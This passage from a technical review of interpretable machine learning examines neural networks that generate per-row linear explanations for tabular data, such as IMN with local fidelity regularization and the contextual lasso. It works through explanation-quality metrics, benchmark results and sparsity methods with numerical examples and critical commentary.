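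Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with SENN on a breast cancer dataset. SENN was clearly less accurate than an ExpO network tuned for accuracy. When they strengthened the ExpO penalty until the two were about equally accurate, LIME's explanation error was 0.0035 for the ExpO network and 0.013 for SENN. But SENN's own weights already serve as an explanation, and they predicted its output at nearby points with an error of only 0.00003. This is good evidence that the gradient penalty ties the weights to the model's local behaviour when the features are the concepts.

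Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people benefit. Participants saw a predicted house price and had to raise it to a target by changing one feature at a time, using the explanation as a guide. The researchers hid the feature names so that nobody could rely on what they knew about houses. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.5 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 15 had no preference. Explanations that hold over a neighbourhood therefore seem to help with this kind of trial-and-error task.

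### Local fidelity regularization

Hammer and colleagues developed a neighbourhood penalty for IMN in June 2026, which they call local fidelity regularization (LFR). They present it as new and cite neither SENN nor ExpO, though it is close to both. Since IMN already generates a linear model for every row, LFR doesn't have to fit one. For each training row x, it works as follows:

1. Generate the intercept and weights for x.
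2. Choose at random a neighbouring row x′ from the same class or, in regression, one with a similar outcome.
3. Draw a random number a between 0 and 1 and form the point x̃ = x + a(x′ − x), which lies between the two rows.
4. Use the weights for x to predict the output at x̃.
5. Run the whole network on x̃, so that it generates new weights, and square the difference between the two predictions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 K times and average the results.

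The training loss adds γ times this average to the prediction error and the L1 penalty. The points in between are necessary because real neighbours may be far apart in a table with many columns. Hammer and colleagues took the idea of using such points from SMOTE, which creates extra examples of rare classes.

Suppose x is (2, 4), x′ is (4, 5) and a is 0.5. Then x̃ is (3, 4.5), and a model that has learned x_1 + 3x_2 outputs 16.5 there. The weights 1 and 3 also give 16.5, so there is no penalty. The weights 7 and 0 give 21, for a squared error of 20.25. An intercept of 14 with zero weights gives 14, for a squared error of 6.25.

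LFR avoids second derivatives because it uses only the network's outputs, but it needs K extra runs of the network per row. SENN's loss already contains a derivative, so gradient descent has to differentiate it again with respect to the network's parameters, which takes more memory and computation. Hammer and colleagues also argue that the derivatives of a deep network are too noisy to serve as a target. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include a network trained with the gradient penalty, so they don't show which method works better.

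The two are closely related. Because the weights for x reproduce the output at x exactly, the error in step 5 is

f(x̃) − f(x) − a × w(x)·(x′ − x)

For a short step, this is approximately a times (∇f(x) − w(x))·(x′ − x). LFR therefore compares the weights with the local effects only in the directions where the row has neighbours. If every neighbour of (2, 4) lies on the line where x_2 is twice x_1, the weights 7 and 0 incur no penalty. At (3, 6), for example, they predict 21, which is correct. When two features always rise and fall together, LFR can't determine which should get the weight.

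The rule for choosing neighbours creates a similar blind spot. The output is 14 at (2, 4), at (5, 3) and at every point on the line between them. An intercept of 14 with zero weights is correct at all these points, so a neighbour with exactly the same outcome can't show whether the model has collapsed into the intercept. The method relies on neighbours whose outcomes are similar but not identical.

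### Choosing the strength of the penalty

To choose γ, Hammer and colleagues compare the infidelity I(γ) on validation data with its value when there is no penalty:

R = I(0) / (I(γ) + I(0))

R is 0.5 if the penalty makes no difference and approaches 1 as infidelity falls to zero. The chosen γ is the one with the highest average of R and a measure of accuracy, such as AUROC.

This score heavily favours low infidelity. A network with no penalty and an AUROC of 0.80 scores (0.80 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, while a network no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50) scores 0.74 if its R is 0.98. In practice the problem is less severe, because R soon gets close to 1 as γ increases, and the choice among the remaining settings then depends on accuracy. Hammer and colleagues report that the chosen γ usually gave an R of 0.98 to 0.99 and nearly the best AUROC.

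### Recovering known effects

The strongest evidence for LFR comes from the artificial data on which IMN had put nearly the whole prediction in the intercept. For the same test row, the network with LFR gave the following values.

| | True value | LFR, multilayer perceptron | LFR, TabResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.9683 | 0.9676 | 0.9674 |
| Effect of x_1 | 0.6670 | 0.6562 | 0.5673 |
| Effect of x_2 | 0.9049 | 0.9130 | 0.9039 |
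| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0118 | 0.0244 |

With the multilayer perceptron, both estimated effects are within 2% of their true values, whereas IMN's estimates were near zero. The test error is almost the same as IMN's 0.0115. With TabResNet, the estimated effect of x_1 is 15% too low but still closer to the truth than IMN's, and the test error falls from 0.0444 to 0.0244.

The collapse disappeared because it now added far more to the loss than the roughly 0.019 by which it reduced the L1 penalty for this row. If x_2 is 0.1 higher at a sampled point, the output there is about 0.09 higher, and zero weights miss this change completely. The squared error is 0.008, which becomes 0.8 when multiplied by the chosen γ of 100. That γ was the largest value Hammer and colleagues tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better. Like the collapse itself, this result comes from one random seed and one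 row.

### Accuracy on seven datasets

Hammer and colleagues then compared AUROC on seven real datasets. They chose datasets on which standard methods do relatively poorly and left out the largest because of the computation required.

| Dataset | Features | Logistic regression | CatBoost | IMN | IMN with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 21 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
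| Blood donation | 4 | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Australian credit | 14 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 144 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 800 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

They conclude that LFR improves accuracy as well as explanations. LFR raised the average by 0.010 and beat IMN on five of seven datasets, but that many wins is quite likely by chance (a sign test gives a p-value of 0.45), and the table has no repeated runs or error bars. Results for the same method can also differ a lot between studies. On German credit, IMN scores 0.794 here but 0.863 in the experiments by Kadra and colleagues, a difference several times larger than the average gain from LFR.

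Some of the comparison methods may not have been tested fairly either. TabNet scored 0.434 on the Australian credit dataset, which is worse than guessing, while logistic regression scored 0.915. TabResNet averaged 0.787, well below IMN, although Kadra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

Logistic regression averaged 0.820, slightly more than IMN with LFR. Each method scored higher than the other on three datasets, and they tied on German credit. Logistic regression uses the same weights for every row, so its weights exactly equal the local effects on the logit and its infidelity is zero. On these datasets as a group, the simplest method in the table would have given a user about the same accuracy and better explanations. The main exception is Jasmine, where IMN with LFR scored 0.855, the best of any method and 0.030 above logistic regression.

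On Christine, LFR reduced AUROC from 0.787 to 0.752. The tuning procedure chose γ = 20 for Christine and Fabert, but a smaller value such as 0.5 gave better test results on both datasets. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to random variation in tuning, which they say is larger when there are many features. They suggest averaging over several random seeds but haven't tested whether that would solve the problem.

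The evidence about explanations is better. On all seven datasets, infidelity fell quickly to near zero as γ increased, so the weights usually predict the model's output for points between similar rows. Hammer and colleagues go too far, though, in writing that LFR "guarantees" faithful explanations. The penalty is an average over sampled points, and training balances it against the prediction error, so an individual row can still have bad weights. The network can also lower the penalty by correcting its weights or by making the function itself straighter, and low infidelity alone doesn't show which happened.

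### Where the true function jumps

Hammer and colleagues note in their introduction that tabular data often requires sharp, discontinuous boundaries, which a linear neighbourhood can't represent. Suppose a benefit pays nothing before age 65 and 1 unit from then on. At 64, the local effect of age is zero, so the gradient penalty favours a weight of zero. That weight is locally correct, but a 64-year-old reading it would conclude that age doesn't matter, although the payments start in a year.

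A penalty on nearby points gives a different weight. If the points are at ages 62, 63, 65 and 66, the least-squares line through the correct value at 64 rises by 0.3 a year. It predicts −0.6 at 62 and 0.6 at 66, where the correct values are 0 and 1. Its average squared error is 0.275, compared with 0.5 for a weight of zero. The network can reduce this error further only by changing its predictions, for example by replacing the jump with a gradual rise. This would make the explanations smoother but give some people near 65 the wrong prediction.

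LFR partly avoids this because it chooses neighbours with the same class or a similar outcome. Most of a 64-year-old's neighbours would also be under 65, so the penalty would not change the jump. The weight would be close to zero, as with the gradient penalty, and the explanation would again omit the threshold.

Results on artificial data with jumps depended heavily on the network. With TabResNet, LFR reduced infidelity, scaled by the size of the steps, from 3.95 to 0.13, but with a multilayer perceptron it fell only from 4.47 to 3.45. Hammer and colleagues don't give prediction errors for these tests, so the low figure for TabResNet could mean that the weights describe each flat stretch well or that the network smoothed out the jumps.

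TICL³, which fits its coefficients to similar rows, has the same difficulty in a form that can be stated exactly. Eisenberg and colleagues prove that its linear score differs from the output of the pretrained network it imitates by at most

(L × Δ + ε) × (1 + d / √s)

L measures how quickly the part of the output that the shared linear model misses can change between similar rows. Δ is the distance, in the pretrained network's representation, from the row to the farthest of its chosen neighbours. ε accounts for the network having seen slightly different examples when it processed each row. d is the distance from the row to the weighted centre of its neighbours, and s is the strength of the penalty on squared coefficients.

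With L = 0.5, Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, d = 0.4 and s = 0.04, the error is at most 0.06 × 3 = 0.18. If the output jumps between similar rows, L might be 5, which raises the bound to 1.53. That bound is useless, because two sets of class probabilities can't be more than 1.41 apart. A good representation can help by placing the rows on either side of a jump far apart, so that no neighbourhood includes both. But then the coefficients come only from rows on one side, and the 64-year-old again gets a weight near zero. A small decision tree would show the start of payments at 65 as a split on age.

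## How the explanations are scored, and what the scores miss

Hammer and colleagues compared a network's weights with known effects for one row. This can reveal a wrong explanation, but not how common such errors are. Larger comparisons use scores that a program can compute for every row. Both studies that scored IMN this way used artificial data from XAI-Bench, a benchmark for explanation methods. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues built it (*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2021) because many scores depend on what value a removed feature would probably have had, given the other features. Researchers can only estimate this on real data, but they can calculate it exactly for data they generated themselves.

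### What each score measures

Suppose a model computes x_1 + 3x_2 and ignores a third feature, x_3. The features are independent and average zero. At the input (2, 4, 5), replacing one feature at a time with its average changes the output by 2, 12 and 0. The table shows scores for three explanations of this prediction. One has the right weights, one uses the division trick, and one puts almost the whole prediction in the intercept.

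| Explanation | Contributions | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Shapley correlation | Scaled infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right weights (1, 3, 0) | 2, 12, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Division trick (7, 0, 0) | 14, 0, 0 | −0.36 | 0.5 | −0.36 | 45 |
| Near-collapse (0.001, 0.003, 0) | 0.002, 0.012, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.98 |

The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the contributions and the changes in the output. It is 1 when the two lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. The published formula uses the absolute size of each change but keeps the sign of each contribution. At (2, −4, 5), it therefore gives −0.96 even though the contributions, 2, −12 and 0, are correct. Using the absolute values of the contributions as well fixes this.

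The monotonicity metric sets every feature to its average, then restores the original values one at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest. The score is the share of steps at which restoring a feature changes the output at least as much as restoring the next one. The division trick ranks x_1 first although x_2 has a larger effect, so it gets one of its two steps wrong. This definition follows the description by Liu and colleagues; the inequality in their formula points the other way.

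Shapley correlation is the Pearson correlation between the contributions and the exact Shapley values. Calculating those values requires the model's expected output for every subset of features, which means 32 subsets for five features and over a million for 20.

None of these three scores depends on the overall size of the contributions. Only monotonicity strictly measures ranking, although Hammer and colleagues describe all three scores that way, because the correlations also depend on relative sizes. The near-collapsed explanation gets a perfect score on all three because its tiny contributions have the right proportions, even though a reader would conclude that no feature matters.

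Infidelity does test the size of the weights, because it uses them to predict how the output changes when the features change. Larger feature changes produce larger errors, so Hammer and colleagues divide infidelity by the variance of the feature changes and call the result scaled infidelity. For small, independent changes, it equals the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the local effects. The division trick's weights differ from the local effects by 6 and 3, so its scaled infidelity is 36 + 9 = 45.

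A row with a replaced value may look unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for it may be meaningless. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses this by removing the highest-ranked features from every training row, training a new model and measuring how much worse it does. Researchers can also compute faithfulness and monotonicity with the retrained models. However, the retrained model did not make the original prediction, and it can make up for a missing feature with a correlated one. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information a feature adds to the data, which may differ from how much the original model relied on it.

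### Scores that conflict

For a curved function, no explanation can satisfy every score. Suppose the output is x² and x is 0.5. The local effect is 1, so a weight with zero infidelity gives a contribution of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley value is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, because x² averages 1 for a standardised feature. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes what happens if x increases slightly, while the second compares this row with the average row.

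Liu and colleagues found similar conflicts in practice. On nonlinear data with moderately correlated features, the breakDown method had the best monotonicity of seven explainers but the worst Shapley correlation. The monotonicity scores ranged only from 0.517 to 0.562, and random attributions (0.525) scored higher than LIME.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that benchmarks can reveal properties of an explanation but generally can't show people what it means. It compares explanations to the mean and the median, which nobody would benchmark to find the better summary of incomes, because each answers a different question. The paper mainly covers post-hoc methods, but the argument applies equally to generated weights, where a high score is useful only if it measures what the reader wants to know.

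### Three artificial datasets

Both IMN studies used three datasets from XAI-Bench. In the standard version, each has five normally distributed features, and the outputs are rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Before rescaling, the functions are:

- Linear: 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4.
- Nonlinear: sin(x_1) + |x_2| + x_3² + exp(x_4).
- Piecewise constant: a step from −1 to 1 where x_1 crosses zero, plus steps through −2, −1, 1 and 2 as x_2 rises, plus 2cos(πx_3) rounded towards zero.

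The fifth feature never matters, and the fourth doesn't matter in the piecewise data. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 rows for training and 100 for testing.

All three functions are sums of single-feature effects, so a neural additive model could represent them. They don't test whether IMN can explain interactions between features, which are the main reason to let each weight depend on the other features. A fourth XAI-Bench dataset would test this. Its weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when the features add up to more than zero, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither study reports results on it.

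### IMN in 2024

Kadra and colleagues compared IMN with eight other methods, using uncorrelated features. Most of these methods explained the predictions of an ordinary TabResNet, whereas IMN explained its own. The table shows three of the five scores for IMN, LIME, random attributions and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model.

| Score | Data | IMN | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Random |
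|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Linear | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.882 | 0.004 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.621 | 0.970 | 0.796 | −0.079 |
| | Piecewise | 0.841 | 0.990 | 0.929 | 0.091 |
| Shapley correlation | Linear | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.942 | −0.016 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.741 | 0.999 | 0.872 | −0.069 |
| | Piecewise | 0.875 | 0.999 | 0.959 | −0.078 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | Linear | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.219 |
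| | Nonlinear | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| | Piecewise | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.132 |

Counting ties, IMN and Kernel SHAP each had the best result in seven of the 15 comparisons. Kadra and colleagues conclude that IMN is as interpretable as the leading explanation methods. But five of IMN's seven wins came on the linear data, where the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression would explain its predictions perfectly. On the other two datasets, IMN won only on infidelity, and LIME had higher faithfulness and Shapley correlation. Kernel SHAP's near-perfect Shapley correlations are expected, since it is designed to estimate Shapley values.

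Some of the differences may also be noise. On the nonlinear data, the ROAR version of faithfulness ranged from −0.06 to 0.05 across all nine methods, and random attributions ranked first. Kadra and colleagues give no error bars for these scores.

### IMN in 2026

Hammer and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds and added IMN with LFR. Several of their scores have the same names as scores in the 2024 study but can't be the same quantities. The table shows random attributions and the best result on the linear data.

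| Score | Random, 2024 | Best, 2024 | Random, 2026 | Best, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness (ROAR) | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Monotonicity (ROAR) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Shapley correlation | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Random attributions don't depend on the model, so their average correlation with the changes in its output should be close to zero. With five features, ignoring the sign of each correlation would raise the average only to about 0.42, which is too low to explain the 0.58. On the nonlinear data, IMN's ROAR faithfulness was 1.38, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Random attributions also had the best monotonicity on two of the three datasets.

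Hammer and colleagues don't give formulas for these scores, but cite Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. According to its *User guidelines*, Quantus' versions of the scores may differ from the originals, and no single score is enough to judge a method.

The Shapley correlations also look doubtful, at least on the nonlinear data, where SHAP scored 0.09, compared with 0.974 in 2024. Since SHAP estimates Shapley values, such a low score probably means there is a problem with the measurement. All the methods scored between −0.04 and 0.13 on that dataset, so those results are weak evidence about IMN.

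### Reading scaled infidelity

The figures for scaled infidelity are easier to check. On the linear data, the squares of the true weights add up to 1 after rescaling, so an explanation whose weights are all zero would score 1. Random weights with a variance of 1 add another 1 for each of the five features, for a total of 6. Hammer and colleagues report 5.98. This match suggests that their features were nearly uncorrelated, because a correlation of 0.5 would give a total of about 5.5.

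The same calculation gives a baseline for the other datasets. Subtracting 5 from the score of random weights gives the score of an explanation in which no feature matters.

| Data | Random | All weights zero (calculated) | LIME | SHAP | IMN | IMN with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 8.81 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

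On the piecewise data, IMN without LFR did about as badly as zero weights would, and even LIME did only slightly better. The baseline is approximate for IMN, because the random weights were used to explain an ordinary TabResNet, while IMN learned its own function. SHAP did worse than zero weights on two datasets, but it isn't designed to predict the effect of small changes.

LFR's scores are by far the lowest on the nonlinear and piecewise data, but the test closely resembles LFR's training. LFR's training penalty is the squared error of the weights at nearby points, and scaled infidelity is the same kind of error divided by the size of the step. Hammer and colleagues also used infidelity to choose the strength of the penalty. LIME and SHAP, in contrast, were applied to a network that wasn't trained to be easy to explain. The results show that the penalty works on new rows, but they don't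 show that generated weights are better explanations than LIME's. A fairer comparison would also apply LIME to the network trained with LFR.

### Evidence from a score that LFR doesn't train on

The Shapley correlation on the piecewise data is more independent evidence. IMN scored 0.34 ± 0.19 without LFR and 0.81 ± 0.02 with it (95% confidence intervals). LIME scored 0.82, SHAP 0.67 and random attributions 0.06, so the score separates explainers from random attributions, at least on this dataset.

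These results are for TabResNet, and the improvement depended on which network generated the weights. With FT-Transformer, which applies attention to the columns of a table, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.75. With NODE, a network built from soft decision trees, it rose only from −0.08 to 0.20, and with a multilayer perceptron it stayed near zero.

The high correlation also helps explain how LFR reached such low infidelity on data full of jumps. The true function is flat between the jumps, so the true local effects and contributions there are zero. A Shapley correlation of 0.81 requires contributions that differ between features, so the network probably replaced the steps with slopes. Tiny weights with the right proportions would also produce a high correlation, though.

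The difference between IMN's Shapley correlations without LFR, 0.875 in 2024 and 0.34 in 2026, is harder to explain. Part of the gap may come from the change in scoring, since LIME's correlation also fell, from 0.959 to 0.82. Chance may account for more of it, because an interval of ±0.19 over ten runs means single runs varied by about 0.3. Kadra and colleagues also combined several versions of the network saved during training, which tends to make the weights more stable, and Hammer and colleagues don't mention doing this. Whatever the cause, the 2024 figure is not a safe guide to how a newly trained IMN will score.

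The ten-seed results are also relevant to the collapse into the intercept, which Hammer and colleagues had shown for only one seed and one row. With a multilayer perceptron on the linear data, IMN's scaled infidelity was 0.96 ± 0.08, almost exactly what weights of zero would score. A collapse seems the most likely explanation, though other wrong weights could give the same figure. LFR reduced the infidelity to 0.07. The other three networks scored 0.03 or less without LFR, so the architecture seems to matter a great deal.

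### Correlated features

Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness generally falls as features become more correlated. On linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 with independent features, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. Kadra and colleagues found the same pattern for IMN, which performed about as well as the leading methods at most levels of correlation.

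An explanation's score can fall without the explanation getting worse. Suppose the model is again x_1 + 3x_2, but the features now have a correlation of 0.99. At (1, 0.99), the contributions are 1 and 2.97. Removing x_2 doesn't change the output, because its expected value given x_1 is 0.99, the value it already had. Removing x_1 changes the output by 0.02. By this measure x_1 is the more important feature, so an explanation with the right weights scores lower.

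The alternative is to draw the replacement value without looking at the other features. Removing x_1 and x_2 then changes the output by 1 and 2.97, which matches the contributions, but the model may process combinations of values that never occur in the data. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for questions about the model, such as why it rejected a loan application. They recommend the first version for questions about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug. The first version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use.

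### Removing features from the census data

The same difficulty affects the feature-removal test that Kadra and colleagues ran on the census data. If a method ranks features well, removing the feature it ranks first should reduce AUROC the most, and removing the one it ranks fifth should reduce it the least. IMN's ranking followed this pattern, but the rankings from the other four methods did not.

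Three of those four failures involved the column "relationship", which records a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife. The decision tree and TabNet ranked it first, CatBoost ranked it second and IMN ranked it eighth. Removing it did less damage than its rank suggested, but the census data also has columns for marital status and sex, which contain much of the same information, so a model could rely heavily on "relationship" and still do well without it. The test therefore favours methods that rank irreplaceable features first, which helps in deciding what data to collect but isn't the same as describing what the model used.

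### Tests with people

Liu and colleagues say their benchmark does not replace human studies. No published study seems to test whether people predict or decide better with weights from a hypernetwork such as IMN. The nearest evidence on decisions is the house-price experiment by Plumb and colleagues. Participants needed fewer steps when a penalty had made the network easier to explain with LIME.

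The closest study of networks with built-in explanations measured teachers' opinions of the explanations. In *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) showed 56 teachers predictions about whether four students would pass an online course. For each prediction, the teachers rated explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations came from a neural additive model, SENN and two versions of InterpretCC, a network that selects a few features or groups of features before predicting.

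| Criterion | Neural additive model | SENN | InterpretCC (features) | InterpretCC (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Helps judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.78 | 3.36 |
| Helps give feedback to the student | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.77 | 3.37 |
| Complete | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Concise | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.68 | 3.72 |

SENN is the closest of these to IMN. Teachers found its explanations the most complete but the least concise, which suggests that teachers would also prefer generated weights to be sparse. But the presentation may have affected the ratings, because Swamy and colleagues had to heavily rework the SENN and additive-model explanations so that teachers could understand them. They call their results preliminary. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) describes this as the first known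 study of how people perceive intrinsically interpretable models. The study didn't test whether the teachers could predict what the models would do, or whether they gave students better help.

The best kind of explanation may also depend on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations in simulated versions of several tasks before testing selected cases on people. In the simulations, explanations that closely followed the model at each point were best for detecting whether it used a forbidden feature. Smoother explanations were better for predicting how it would respond to changed inputs, because the closer-fitting ones captured small fluctuations and missed the main trend. Minimizing infidelity over tiny steps may therefore be the wrong goal when someone wants to know what would happen if their income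 rose by a third.

People can calculate a prediction from its generated weights even if those weights are misleading, so a useful experiment would have participants predict the model's output for rows whose weights they haven't seen. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a suitable design. Its participants learn how a simulated AI classifies time series from explanations that are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, then predict its answers without explanations. Researchers could run the same test with weights from IMN, trained with and without LFR.

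## Sparse weights through penalties and projection

An explanation can be correct but too long to use. With 25 features, a reader gets 25 weights for every prediction, and many of them may hardly matter. IMN uses an L1 penalty to shorten the list, and Hammer and colleagues kept that penalty for accuracy and sparsity. But when IMN collapsed into the intercept in their experiment, the feature weights were close to zero but not exactly zero.

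### Small weights and exact zeros

In ordinary regression, an L1 penalty does produce exact zeros, and the resulting method is the lasso. Suppose the best value of a single weight without a penalty is a. Minimising

½(w − a)² + λ|w|

moves a towards zero by λ and stops there if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a value of 0.08 becomes 0.

Gradient descent usually misses that zero. The slope of the penalty is λ for any positive weight and −λ for any negative one, so the steps don't get smaller as the weight approaches zero. If each step is 0.01, a weight of 0.004 moves to −0.006, then back to 0.004. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) describes the usual remedy, a proximal step, which takes a gradient step for the prediction error alone, then moves the weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it gets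 there. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) recommends the same step for neural networks.

Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, prove that ordinary gradient descent can also solve the L1 problem exactly after a change of variables. They write each weight as a product, w = uv, and penalise λ(u² + v²)/2, which is smooth. For a given w, this penalty is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals λ|w|. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, extend the idea to whole groups of weights and to products of more than two factors.

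All these remedies act on a network's own parameters, which stay fixed after training, so a parameter that reaches zero is zero for every input. A per-instance linear model needs weights that are zero for some inputs and not for others. The network computes these weights as outputs, from parameters that all inputs share. An output that varies smoothly from −0.2 for one patient to 0.3 for another passes through zero, but few if any real patients will fall exactly at that point.

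Rounding small weights to zero afterwards would require an arbitrary cut-off and could change the prediction. For example, if 500 features each have a weight of 0.009 and a value of 1, removing them lowers the output by 4.5.

Penalizing a dictionary of linear models, as in contextual explanation networks, doesn't solve the problem either because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, nothing encourages the combined model to be sparse. For example, the average of the sparse weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which has no zeros.

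### A separate model for each training row

An earlier method avoids the network altogether. Yamada, Takeuchi and colleagues (2016), in *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression*, give every training row i its own list of weights w_i and fit all the lists together. They minimise the squared prediction errors plus two penalties:

λ_1 × (sum over pairs of r_ij ‖w_i − w_j‖) + λ_2 × (sum over rows of ‖w_i‖_1²)

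The number r_ij measures how closely rows i and j are linked, and the first penalty pulls the weights of linked rows together. Without this penalty, the data could not determine the weights. The second penalty squares the sum of each row's absolute weights. A plain L1 penalty strong enough to remove irrelevant features would often set all of a row's weights to zero. The squared penalty pushes weights toward zero less strongly as the row's total shrinks, so at least one weight stays nonzero.

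Yamada and colleagues tested the localized lasso on 53 drugs, predicting each drug's toxicity to three types of cancer cell from the activity of 1,106 genes. They trained on 48 drugs at a time and linked each drug to the five with the most similar gene activity. Over nine toxicity measures, its average error was 0.760, compared with 0.812 for the elastic net (a lasso with an added squared penalty) and 0.926 for the lasso. The localized lasso used about 63 genes across all drugs, while the version without the sparsity penalty used nearly all of them. The lasso used about nine, and in some cases kept only the intercept.

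The fitted model has no rule for turning a new drug's features into weights. Yamada and colleagues instead choose the weights with the smallest total distance to those of the linked training rows, counting closer links more heavily. If there is one feature and three equally close linked rows have weights of 1, 1 and 4, the chosen weight is the median, 1. If the new drug has no known links, they average the weights of all the training rows, so the model is no longer specific to that drug.

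The results therefore depend on how the rows are linked, as *A Bayesian approach to multi-task learning with network lasso* (2021) also observes. Another problem is that every additional training row adds a full list of weights to estimate. Thompson and colleagues could compare the localized lasso with their own method, the contextual lasso, only on small datasets, where they linked rows with similar context features. The localized lasso's predictions improved with more data, but much less than those of the contextual lasso.

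### One budget for all contexts

The contextual lasso uses a network to generate the weights, so a new row needs no links. The network receives only the context features c, so the weights w(c) can't shift toward whichever explanatory feature is largest in a row. IMN's L1 penalty encourages that shift.

Thompson and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit. Training minimises the prediction error subject to

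(1/n) × (sum over training rows of ‖w(c_i)‖_1) ≤ B

where n is the number of rows and B is a budget for the absolute size of the weights. A smaller budget gives sparser models. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can use many features in one context and none in another. A separate limit for each row would hold back the contexts where many features matter.

To enforce the budget, Thompson and colleagues add a projection layer at the end of the network. The earlier layers output ordinary dense weights for all the rows. The projection layer replaces them with the closest set of weights that meets the budget, where closeness means the sum of squared differences. It does so in four steps:

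1. Collect the absolute values of all the dense weights from all the rows and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. For each position k in the list, add up the k largest values, subtract the total budget nB and divide by k.
3. Find the last position at which the value in the list is larger than the result of step 2. That result is the threshold θ.
4. Move every weight towards zero by θ, and set it to zero if its absolute value is below θ.

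Suppose there are two homes and a budget of 1 per home, or 2 in total. For a home in the inner city, the network outputs the weights 1.7 for renovation, −0.8 for floor and 0.3 for elevator. For a home farther out, it outputs 1.0, −0.2 and 0.4.

| k | k-th largest value | Sum of the k largest | (Sum − 2) / k | Is the value larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.30 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.35 | Yes |
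| 3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.475 | No |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.44 | No |
| 6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.40 | No |

The last "yes" is at k = 3, so θ is 0.5. The inner-city home keeps a weight of 1.2 on renovation and −0.3 on floor, and the other home keeps only 0.5 on renovation. The absolute values add up to 1.5 for the first home and 0.5 for the second, an average of 1. If the dense weights don't exceed the budget, the layer should leave them as they are, because these steps would give a negative θ.

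The network no longer has to output exact zeros, because any dense weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. Scaling up all its outputs does not loosen the budget, because θ rises with them. The layer does not by itself force the model to be sparse, since the network could still spread the budget thinly over every feature. But under a tight budget, giving weight to weak features usually lowers accuracy.

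Gradients can pass through all four steps, so the whole network trains together. A weight that the layer sets to zero gets no gradient from that row. It can still become nonzero later, because other rows change the parameters that produce it.

Users may also know what sign some of the weights should have. In the Beijing model, Thompson and colleagues required the weights on elevators and renovation to be nonnegative. They prove that it is enough to set any negative dense weights for these features to zero before the projection.

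### A fixed threshold for new rows

Thompson and colleagues compute θ only during training. When training ends, they run all the training rows through the network once more, store the resulting threshold, and apply it to every new row.

Repeating the projection for each new row would give different weights. If the inner-city home were projected alone with a budget of 1, the threshold would be 0.75 and its weights would shrink to 0.95 and −0.05. With the stored threshold of 0.5, its weights are 1.2 and −0.3, and its prediction doesn't depend on which other rows the user submits with it. A new home whose dense weights are all below 0.5 in absolute value gets only zeros, so its prediction is just the intercept.

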